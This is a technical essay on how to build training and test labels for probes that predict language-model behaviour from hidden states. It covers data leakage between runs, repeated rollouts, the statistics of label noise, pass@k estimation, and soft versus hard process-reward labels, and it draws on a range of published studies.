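If an experimenter saves 20 hidden states from each of 500 runs, the dataset has 10,000 rows but only 500 independent outcomes. Neighbouring rows from the same run are nearly identical and always have the same label. A probe can therefore reach a low training error by recognizing individual runs, without learning anything that generalizes to new runs.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem with AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, they first trained a network to predict the winner from a board position using complete games between human players. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a winner, so the network memorized the results of the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set.

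The researchers then had the program play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The gap between them, which measures overfitting, shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The drop in test error is harder to interpret because the games now came from the program instead of humans.

One sampled outcome per position was enough to train AlphaGo's value network to be a good estimator. A single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with AlphaGo's strongest policy network and used 15,000 times less computation. Silver and colleagues would have preferred to estimate the value under perfect play, but they settled for the expected outcome under that policy because they could sample from it.

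A linear probe has far fewer weights than AlphaGo's network and memorizes less easily, but copying each label to 20 rows does little to prevent the accidental fits described earlier.

Copying labels also gives long runs more weight. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 5 steps and the other half fail after 20. If the hidden state carries no information about the outcome, the best constant prediction for a new run is 0.5. But only 5 of every 25 rows have a positive label, so a probe trained on all the rows will output 0.2. The result Subhnil and colleagues prove includes this weighting, which changes the average over prefixes that $h$ does not distinguish, but not the expected outcome at any particular prefix. Weighting each row by one over the number of rows in its run corrects for this. Taking one prefix per run, as Silver and colleagues did, also solves the problem.

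Training and test data should not share a run, and when a prompt has several runs, all of them should go in the same set. Most attempts at an easy problem succeed, so a probe that has memorized the problem could otherwise guess the result. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) followed this rule with ten sampled responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and also kept two of their seven prompt sources only for testing.

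The damage from a bad split may not show up in the main score. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by run for comparison, 97.6% of the validation runs shared a problem with a training run. The AUROC rose by less than 0.01 for both models. But for the smaller model, the estimated difference between the probe's miss rates on two kinds of failure more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.085.

A leak can even push a score below chance. The question-answering dataset *NQ-Swap* stores its examples in pairs of nearly identical versions with opposite labels. In one version the supplied text conflicts with the model's memory, and in the other it doesn't. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 0.244 when the rows were split at random, and 0.56 when both versions of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

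### Predicting behaviour from the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used single-run labels to skip generation when its result is already predictable. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning and then choose an answer on 27 text-classification datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact checking. For each prompt, they saved the last token's hidden state at layer 18 of 32. They then trained a linear probe on these states to predict the answer the model would give, whether or not that answer was right.

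The researchers let the probe answer only when it was confident. On a validation set, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of its predictions matched the model's eventual answer. When the probe's confidence was above the threshold, the system returned its prediction without the model generating any text. Otherwise, the model reasoned as usual.

This reduced inference compute by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and fell by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. Replacing the model's answer did little harm because the model was more likely to be wrong where the probe mispredicted its answer. Probes trained only on other datasets for the same kind of task reduced compute by 81% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

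Results for other behaviours varied. The probe made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse on 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but on only 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. It rarely made confident predictions about whether the output would follow a required JSON format, and it made none on one of the three datasets. Longer outputs were slightly harder to predict.

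These labels support the claim that when the probe is confident, the hidden state at the end of the prompt usually predicts what the model then does. They are much less informative about the prompts on which the probe is not confident. On those prompts, the model may have been about to choose almost at random, or it may have been certain to give one answer that the probe couldn't decode from the hidden state. Running the same prompts several times would distinguish the two cases, but Ashok and May report no repeated runs and give no sampling temperature.

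The same gap affects their main negative result. When they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it. That is plausible, but some of the wrong answers may also have resulted from random sampling on questions that the model gets right in other runs. The failure also doesn't extend to all tasks, since the probe in the code experiment described earlier predicted correctness from the prompt.

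### Predicting correctness after four tokens

David (2025) asked in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* how early in a written solution a probe can predict whether the final answer will be correct. The main model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. At ten points, from 4 to 512 tokens into the solution, David pooled the final-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens and compressed the result to at most 128 numbers. David then fitted a linear probe for correctness on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

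After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.76. The AUROC stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred tokens. A predictor that used prefix length and next-token uncertainty reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success within the first few tokens.

Each problem had one greedy run, so the realized and expected outcomes are the same and the labels contain no sampling noise. Randomness after the prefix therefore cannot explain why the probe's score is imperfect. The result applies only to greedy decoding, since a problem that the model solves greedily might have a success rate of 60% or 95% under sampling.

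Much of the score could come from differences in difficulty between problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time, which matches the probe's accuracy. Its AUROC would be 0.77. The probe does provide some information beyond the easy/hard label, because its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But problems within each group also differ in difficulty, and one run per problem isn't enough to test whether the probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

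Solutions were limited to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached the limit. Judging by the solve rates, about 620 solutions counted as incorrect. Many of these may have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting which solutions would be long.

The earliest probe used the hidden state after four tokens of the solution. The experiment had no probe on the prompt alone, so it can't show that the signal emerges during those tokens. The hidden state may have contained the signal before the model wrote anything.

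## Estimating the average outcome with repeated rollouts

A single run can fail because the prefix is hopeless or because the draw was unlucky. Running the generator repeatedly from the same prefix shows which is more likely. If 9 of 20 rollouts succeed, the expected outcome is probably near 0.45, even though the original run failed.

To label a prefix with repeated rollouts, the experimenter fixes the decoding setting, gives the model the exact tokens of the prefix, draws $K$ independent rollouts and measures the property of each finished output. The label is the mean of the $K$ results if the target is the expected outcome, their median if it is a typical value, or their histogram if it is the full distribution. The probe's input is still the hidden state at the prefix, so the extra rollouts require more computation to build the training data but not to run the probe.

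The rollouts have to come from the policy that the probe should describe, because even small departures change the target. Subhnil and colleagues included one greedy completion in every set of 8 or 16 rollouts and sampled the rest at temperature 0.7. The toy prefix has a success rate of 0.36 under sampling, but its greedy completion fails, so these labels would average 0.315 with 8 rollouts and about 0.34 with 16. The researchers also stopped each rollout after 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could run to about 16,000, so a prefix that usually needs a long continuation would get too low a rate.

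### An early example

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a large experiment with labels of this kind. The researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in the TriviaQA dataset. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter language model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly.

If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", rather than one copy labeled with a computed success rate. With log loss, these 30 labels train the model toward the same prediction as one label of 0.67.

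On held-out trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and separated questions that the model usually answered correctly from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. With training on trivia alone, results on other tasks varied. The AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems, and calibration was often poor. Adding three more tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on the mathematics problems to 0.752, even though the training data still did not include those problems.

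The experiment trained the whole network along with the new output, so it shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, not what its hidden states already contain. A success rate also doesn't quite measure knowledge. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked at random.

### The error in one label

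For a yes-or-no property with success probability $p$, the average of $K$ independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.22 for 5 rollouts, 0.125 for 16 and 0.07 for 50. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

With 5 rollouts per prefix, the labels can rank two prefixes incorrectly. If the true success rates are 0.4 and 0.6, the weaker prefix gets the higher label 17% of the time, and the two labels tie another 20%.

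When success is rare, a prefix can get a label of zero even though success is possible. A prefix with a 10% chance of success has a 43% chance of producing no successes in 8 rollouts and a 19% chance of producing none in 16. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A published selection rule had removed 218 problems because the model never earned a reward on them in at least one training run. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

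### Dividing a fixed budget

Errors in individual labels matter less for training, because a probe fits many labels at once. An experimenter with a limited number of rollouts can measure a few prefixes accurately or many prefixes roughly. When the probe's target is a mean, measuring many prefixes roughly usually trains a better probe.

To see why, take a group of prefixes with hidden states so similar that the probe has to give them all the same prediction. Their true expected outcomes vary around the group's average with variance $\tau^2$. Single outcomes vary around each prefix's own expected outcome with variance $\sigma^2$. A label averaged over $K$ rollouts therefore differs from the group's average with variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K$. If the experimenter spends $B$ rollouts on the group, there are $B/K$ such labels, and their average has variance

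$$\frac{K}{B}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right) = \frac{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{B}$$

The $\sigma^2$ term doesn't depend on $K$, because extra rollouts make each label less noisy but leave fewer labels to average, and the two effects cancel. The $\tau^2$ term grows with $K$, because a smaller sample of prefixes represents the group less well. One rollout per prefix is therefore best, unless $\tau^2$ is zero, in which case $K$ makes no difference.

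The earlier example of two equally common prefixes with the same hidden state and success rates of 0.36 and 0.9 gives $\tau^2 = 0.073$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.160$. With 4,000 rollouts to spend, the trade-off looks like this:

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of one label at p = 0.5 | Prefixes labelled | Standard error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4,000 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 800 | 0.011 |
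| 16 | 0.125 | 250 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 80 | 0.031 |

Roughly the same trade-off applies to a linear probe trained with squared error, even though it doesn't sort prefixes into groups, because each of its weights is a weighted sum of the labels. Here $\tau^2$ is the variation in expected outcomes that the probe can't predict from the hidden state. Few distinct prefixes also make it easier for the probe to fit the labels by chance, however accurate the labels are.

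With one rollout per prompt, this method is the same as the usual one of training on single outcomes, which already trains the probe to predict the expected outcome when the loss is squared error or log loss. The two methods differ for prefixes from the middle of a run, because the usual method labels them all with that run's outcome. Drawing one new rollout from each of 20 prefixes gives 20 separate outcomes. If the prefixes are evenly spaced, this takes about as much compute as 10 complete runs, since each rollout generates only the remainder. Ten new runs on new prompts might be a better use of that compute, because they also add new prefixes.

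Human annotation involves a similar choice between labelling more examples and labelling the same examples repeatedly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proves that labelling many examples once is better when the annotators' accuracy exceeds a threshold. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reviews experiments in which repeated labels helped some decision-tree learners when the labels were very noisy, but single labels on more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. The comparison with rollouts is loose because an annotator who disagrees with the majority has usually made a mistake, whereas an unusual rollout is part of the average that the probe should predict.

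### When to repeat rollouts

The calculation assumes that new prefixes cost nothing. A new programming task, however, may need a person to write the task and its tests. If each new prefix costs as much as $c$ rollouts, the budget covers $B/(c+K)$ prefixes, and the variance is smallest at

$$K = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

In the example, $\sigma/\tau$ is about 1.5. The best number of rollouts per prefix is therefore one or two if a new prefix uses as much of the budget as one rollout, and about seven if it uses as much as 20.

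If the set of prompts is fixed, adding rollouts always helps, but the benefit levels off. The variance of a label around the group's average is 0.233 with one rollout, 0.083 with 16 and 0.076 with 50. It can't fall below 0.073, the value of $\tau^2$.

Repeated rollouts are also necessary when the label is a non-linear function of the success rate, because errors then don't average out. For example, many training methods select "hard" prompts by checking whether the success rate is at most 10%. With 8 rollouts, only prompts with no successes meet this threshold, so a prompt with a true rate of 5% is labeled easy 34% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% is labeled hard 27% of the time.

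Chakma and colleagues measured how often such labels change. They sampled answers from a small Qwen model to 1,023 mathematics problems and compared the sets of hard problems found in separate evaluations. They measured agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. Agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts. With 32 rollouts, agreement was 0.798 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.751 between evaluations of separately trained models, so most of the apparent difference between the trained models was sampling noise.

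Combining several thresholded labels can make the final label less accurate. Suppose five evaluations use 8 rollouts each, and a prompt counts as hard only if all five label it hard. A prompt with a true success rate of 5% is then labeled hard only 13% of the time. Pooling the 40 rollouts and applying the threshold once labels it correctly 95% of the time. Training a probe on the raw outcomes and applying the threshold to its predictions can avoid the problem in a similar way.

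One sampled length per prompt is enough to train a probe toward the median of all lengths that share a hidden state, but using each prompt's own median as a label requires sampling that prompt repeatedly. Measuring how much one prompt's outcomes vary also requires repeated sampling, because a single rollout gives no information about spread.

### Labels for testing

A test set needs more rollouts per prefix if the experimenter wants to know how close the predictions are to the true success rates. Noise in the test labels adds $p(1-p)/K$ to the squared error at each prefix. At $p = 0.5$, a perfect probe would have a squared error of 0.05 against labels from 5 rollouts and 0.005 against labels from 50. Noise also lowers rank correlations. This may explain part of the lower score that Lugoloobi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B, the model with only 5 rollouts per question. (Few rollouts can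 also bias an estimate of the best achievable score.)

Comparing two probes is easier. If their predictions for a prefix are $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the outcome is $Y$, the difference between their squared errors is

$$(g_1 - Y)^2 - (g_2 - Y)^2 = g_1^2 - g_2^2 - 2Y(g_1 - g_2)$$

The difference is linear in $Y$, so using one outcome per prefix gives the right value on average. By the same budget calculation as before, the comparison is most precise with one rollout on each of many prefixes.

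Dorner and Hardt prove a related result for accuracy. A benchmark designer compares two yes-or-no classifiers using a fixed budget of noisy labels, and can either label more items once or take majority votes over fewer items. For a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. A numerical search over billions of smaller cases found the same. Part of the intuition is that a majority vote of three increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, while tripling the number of items has the same effect as increasing the gap by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

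Work on human ratings of AI systems gives the opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends more responses per item, and metrics sensitive to the whole distribution of responses. These results don't necessarily contradict Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which covers only accuracy against a majority label. Metrics that compare distributions need several responses per item to estimate each distribution.

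### Output length with 16 rollouts per prompt

Wang and colleagues tested repeated labels for predicting output length. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.8 from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using prompts from school mathematics, coding, long documents and chat. For the typical prompt, a response's length differed from the prompt's median by 16 to 43 tokens on average, or 11.5% to 18.2% of the median length, depending on the model and task.

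Their probe was a small two-layer network that read the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and assigned probabilities to ranges of response length. One version used the median of the 16 lengths as its label, and the other used their histogram. Both took the median of the predicted distribution as their final prediction. The researchers also trained the probe on one sampled length per prompt. The table gives the average absolute error in tokens when the correct answer is the median length of 16 test responses.

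| Model and task | Constant guess | One length | Median of 16 | Histogram of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 59.6 | 33.6 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen, coding | 56.4 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, long documents | 146.1 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, chat | 264.9 | 130.6 | 124.5 | 113.6 |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama, coding | 37.8 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Llama, long documents | 95.7 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
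| Llama, chat | 213.3 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 93.4 |

On average across the four tasks, training on median labels instead of single lengths reduced the error by 8% for Qwen and 5% for Llama. Histogram labels reduced it by 14% and 8%. Wang and colleagues also report that the average error for Qwen rose from 60.7 to 80.9 tokens when they replaced median labels with single lengths in both training and testing. About three quarters of that increase comes from noisier test labels, because the error rises only to 66.2 when only the training labels change.

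Even the smaller gains required 16 times as many generated responses. Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment that held the total number of training responses fixed, so sampling each prompt $k$ times meant using only $1/k$ as many prompts. On mathematics, one response per prompt was best, as the budget calculation predicts. On long documents, repeated sampling helped. The histogram probe's error for Qwen fell from 65.4 tokens with one response to each of 3,789 prompts to 57.8 with three responses to each of about 1,263. For Llama, five responses per prompt reduced the error from 43.5 to 40.8. On chat, the gains were about 2 tokens for each model, similar to the variation between repeated trials.

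(The paper compares these results with an earlier method, TRAIL-Last, which makes the benefit of repetition look larger. The figures here use its own probe trained on single lengths, so that the method stays the same.)

The long-document results show that one rollout per prompt isn't always best in practice. The budget calculation assumes that the probe averages noisy labels, but a two-layer network can memorize some of them instead. Histograms may make memorization less harmful, although the researchers did not test this explanation. For the 7,473 mathematics prompts, their theorem guarantees nothing at 16 rollouts per prompt. Its stated probability of failure includes the term $4Ne^{-K/8}$, where $N$ is the number of training prompts and $K$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, and this term is greater than 1 until $K$ reaches 83.

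### Rollout labels inside a solution

Subhnil and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rollout labels for prefixes in the middle of a solution. They trained one probe on success rates from 8 or 16 rollouts and another on final outcomes, and used both to locate the step at which a mathematics solution became unrecoverable. When the probes were given only hidden states, the rollout-trained probe was clearly better in only one of five training runs. Neither probe beat a simple rule that selects a late step based on the solution's length. The probes also differed in architecture and in how they chose the step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

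The rollout-trained probe's predicted success rates had a larger absolute error than a constant prediction of zero. Even a probe that had learned the mean could have produced this result, because absolute error is minimised by predicting the median, and many of the measured rates were zero.

The labels were also unstable. The researchers measured 815 of the failed solutions twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and 84 of the labels changed from one kind of failure to another. They suspect this noise is the main reason their probes could not locate the failing step.

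### A distribution at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a more detailed way of collecting rollouts, called forking-paths analysis. It starts with one complete response, the base path, which can be the greedy output. At every token position, the method lists up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5%. It appends each of these tokens to the text so far and samples 30 completions. A second language model extracts the final answer from each completion. The outcome distribution at position $t$ is then

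$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid s_t)\, o_{t,w}$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix, $p(w \mid s_t)$ is the probability of next token $w$, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after that token.

Using the known next-token probabilities removes the noise from sampling that token. At the toy prefix, the method would draw 30 completions after each of A, B and C. Only completions after B can succeed, so the estimate is 0.4 times their success rate, with a standard error of 0.022. Ninety ordinary rollouts would have a standard error of 0.051, and it would take 480 to reach 0.022. The gain is this large because the first token nearly determines the outcome. At most positions in a text, the gain would be much smaller.

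Bigelow and colleagues' formula for $o_{t,w}$ also weights each sampled completion by its probability. Random sampling already produces likely completions more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice. After B, for example, 30 samples would typically include 27 successes with probability 0.9 and 3 failures with probability 0.1. Weighting them by those probabilities gives a success rate of 99% instead of 90%. Long completions can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so a few of them could dominate the result. A plain average of the 30 answers would estimate the expected outcome without this distortion.

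The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question about an actress, the correct answer remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token. The model then wrote a different actress's name, and nearly all the probability moved to the wrong answer. Using a statistical test, the researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task that required joining the last letters of names, but in none on a simple coin-flip task. Expected outcomes can therefore change sharply within a few words, so a label measured at one token may be wrong for the next.

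This level of detail took about a million generated tokens for each base path. Subhnil and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing solutions into steps of at least 400 tokens, drawing rollouts at about every second step, and adding more rollouts at selected points.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe could replace these rollouts. They ran forking-paths analysis on Llama-3.2 3B's answers to ten algebra word problems from the AQuA dataset, then trained a linear probe to predict the distribution $o_t$ from the model's hidden state at token $t$. They scored the probe by KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the correct one and is zero for a perfect prediction.

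| Prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma-2 2B's hidden states for the same text | 0.19 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

The researchers held out token positions from the same responses as the training positions, so the similarity of neighbouring hidden states helps the probe. Copying the distribution from the nearest training token might also have scored well, but Zur and colleagues report no such baseline. The comparison with the most common answer is also weak. A fixed guess can't follow changes along the response, and the usual form of KL divergence is infinite when a prediction gives zero probability to an answer that sometimes occurs. The paper doesn't explain how its calculation avoided this.

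The comparison with Gemma is more useful because Gemma's probe had the same training and test positions, so it could also benefit from neighbouring tokens. Its loss was still higher, so Llama's hidden states may contain information about Llama's likely answers that is harder to recover from the text alone. However, Gemma is a smaller model and may represent the algebra less well. The experiment suggests that a linear probe can follow the outcome distribution along a response it has partly seen, but it used only ten problems.

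## Defining and estimating the best completion

The highest result from 20 rollouts of a prefix is as easy to record as the mean, but harder to interpret. It tends to rise with the number of rollouts, and the true maximum depends on which completions are included.

### Which endings remain possible

A language model can always abandon a faulty answer and start again, so the maximum of a property such as "ends with the right answer" over all possible completions is 1 at almost every prefix. A probe trained to predict this maximum would have almost no variation to predict. A length limit changes the maximum only for prefixes that are already near the limit. Discarding unlikely tokens removes some completions but usually leaves far too many to search.

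The target is informative when the rules make some endings unreachable from a prefix. For example, a molecule generator that can't remove blocks and must stop at eight has to keep a badly chosen first block, so attaching one may immediately lower the best binding strength it can still reach. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target number, and each step replaces two numbers with their result. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 search paths for a game with four numbers (6 pairs × 4 operations, then 3 × 4, then 1 × 4), so a short program can check them all. *FINEREASON* (2025) similarly labels an intermediate puzzle state as solvable if at least one valid solution can be reached from it.

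The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a completion. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer to write out its search for a solution to six-number Countdown puzzles, including steps marked BACK that return to an earlier set of numbers. If completions may include BACK, every state of a solvable puzzle can still lead to the target. *ChainSearch* therefore counts only forward arithmetic, which gives each state an exact yes-or-no label for whether the target can still be reached.

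One of their training examples shows why this label needs an exhaustive check. The inputs are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The search multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, abandons this branch and then succeeds with 10 × 50 − 75. But the abandoned branch could also have reached the target, because 3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. Labelling states by whether the search abandoned them would have marked this solvable state as unsolvable.

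Linear probes on the model's activations could predict both whether the target was still reachable and whether the final expression would be correct. For final correctness, the AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers also computed a direction for each label by subtracting the average activation of negative cases from that of positive cases. The two directions were only partly aligned. They agreed best at attention heads, where their cosine similarity was about 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 unrelated ones). Pushing the activations along such directions did not consistently improve the model's solutions.

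Some of these reachability labels depend on tokens that come slightly later, because the researchers gave every token they probed within a step the label of the state that the step produces. A probe that reads the 6 in "6 * 75" therefore has to predict whether the next state will be solvable before the model has written the second number.

### Exact values in games and mazes

In a two-player game, the maximum over all completions is too high, because it counts endings where the opponent blunders. The usual target is the result when both sides play perfectly, so the maximum becomes a minimum wherever the opponent moves. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) records this result as 1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss, and computes it for chess endgames by working backward from checkmate. Full-size Connect Four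 has about 4.5 trillion positions, but the solver in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) returns the exact result of a position and the number of moves until it is reached.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check a network's value estimates against the true value of every legal position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports doing this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its value estimates were poor in positions it had rarely or never visited. In many positions, the network picked the winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. A network can therefore play well without accurately estimating the best outcome, so a failed probe for that outcome doesn't show that the network plays badly.

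Results from mazes support the same conclusion. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer to predict the best move in an unfamiliar environment from a record of earlier exploration. In 5 × 5 grids, it took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. Yet its internal computations matched neither standard approach (learning values from rewards or planning with a model of the environment).

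Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, using best moves computed from the complete game tree, and examined how the models' internal features grouped the boards. After training, the features in the middle layers of the best model grouped boards mainly by how far the game had progressed (an F-statistic of 2,330), and much less by the strategic situation, such as having to block or being able to force a win (194). These figures come from the main axis of a two-dimensional map of the features, so they show which information dominates, and a probe trained specifically on the strategic situation might still find it.

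### The best ending and the most probable one

The completion that scores best on the property can be far from the most probable one, which beam search looks for. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small transformer that writes routes through 17 × 17 mazes and gets the full reward only for a shortest route. Every solvable maze has a shortest route, so the best-completion value at the start is 1. But the weakest of seven starting checkpoints sampled a shortest route only 0.012% of the time, and the strongest 0.83%. If each checkpoint's rate were the same for every maze, 64 rollouts per maze would find a shortest route in fewer than 1% of mazes with the weakest checkpoint and in about 41% with the strongest.

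The same gap appears in ordinary question answering. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) sampled answers from four language models, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. On one common group of questions, always taking the most probable token (temperature zero) gave a wrong answer, but a good completion was easy to find by sampling, which had a fairly high success rate at a temperature slightly above zero.

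### Success within k tries

The usual way to limit the search is to allow $k$ rollouts and ask whether any of them succeeds. If each one succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$S_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At the toy prefix, where $p$ is 0.36, the chance of at least one success is 0.74 in three tries and 0.99 in ten. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of tries that gives a 63% chance of success, which is $-1/\ln(1-p)$. The hardness is 2.2 at the toy prefix and about 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001.

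For any fixed $k$, a higher $p$ means a higher $S_k$. The two targets therefore rank prefixes in the same order, and a predictor has the same rank correlation with both, but the spacing between values differs. With ten tries, success rates of 0.5 and 0.9 both become more than 0.999, while rates of 0.01 and 0.1 become 0.10 and 0.65. As $k$ grows, $S_k$ approaches 1 at every prefix with any chance of success, so the target again becomes an uninformative constant across these prefixes.

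This equivalence holds for exact success rates, but it can fail for a probe's predictions. Suppose every prefix with hidden state A has a success rate of 0.45, while half of the prefixes with hidden state B always succeed and half always fail. The best predictions of $p$ are 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks higher. Within five tries, however, prefixes with state A succeed 95% of the time, and those with state B still succeed only 50% of the time. An experimenter who needs $S_5$ should therefore train the probe on labels for $S_5$, because transforming predictions of $p$ can give the wrong order.

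These labels have to come from a limited number of rollouts. If $c$ out of $n$ rollouts succeed, plugging $c/n$ into the formula gives too low an answer on average. The reason is that $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function, so underestimating $p$ raises it by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator without this bias:

$$\hat{S}_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

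The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ rollouts that contain no success. With 16 rollouts, 2 successes and $k = 8$, a group misses both successes with probability 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.23, so the estimate is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. Using 2/16 as the success probability instead gives $1 - (14/16)^8 = 0.66$.

The higher number may not be closer to the truth for this prefix. If $p$ is 1/8, the correct value of $S_8$ is 0.66, the same as the plug-in answer. But some other sets of 16 rollouts from the prefix will contain only one success or none, and the unbiased estimates for those sets are 0.5 and 0. Over all possible sets, the unbiased estimator averages 0.66 and the plug-in formula averages 0.57. A probe trained with squared error averages its labels in the same way, so unbiased labels are the better choice.

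Both formulas assume independent rollouts from one policy and one prefix. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes setting $n$ to the number of test cases for a single program, since a program run on ten tests is still only one rollout. Rollouts at different temperatures can be independent, but each has its own success rate, so the chance that all fail is the product of their separate failure rates. Success within $k$ rollouts is useful in practice only if someone can tell which one succeeded, for example by running the program's tests.

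### Hard and soft labels

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, commonly use one of two labels based on rollouts, or sampled completions. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) samples several completions after a step. The soft label is the share that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does.

The soft label estimates $p$. The hard label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes as a maximum over $K$ rollouts, is what the unbiased estimator gives when $n$ and $k$ both equal $K$. A probe trained on hard labels with squared error or log loss therefore learns to predict success within $K$ tries. Its target depends on $K$:

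| True success rate | Average soft label | Average hard label, 8 rollouts | Average hard label, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) compares soft and hard labels using 8 rollouts per step and notes that the estimated labels become more accurate with more rollouts. This is true of soft labels, but extra rollouts also change the quantity that hard labels estimate, so hard labels made with different numbers of rollouts aren't comparable.

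*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on hard labels, which count a step as correct if any completion succeeds, with models trained on soft labels, which give the fraction of completions that succeed. Hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered their data, but the difference was much smaller before filtering. One suggested reason is that soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the line between correct and incorrect steps. Another is that a success rate estimated from 8 rollouts is very noisy. The paper recommends using hard labels.

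This advice suits those models because they are meant to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. A correct first step on a difficult problem may have a success rate of only 0.1 because the remaining steps are hard. Labeling the step 0.1 would wrongly suggest that it is incorrect, but 0.1 is the right label for a probe that predicts the expected outcome.

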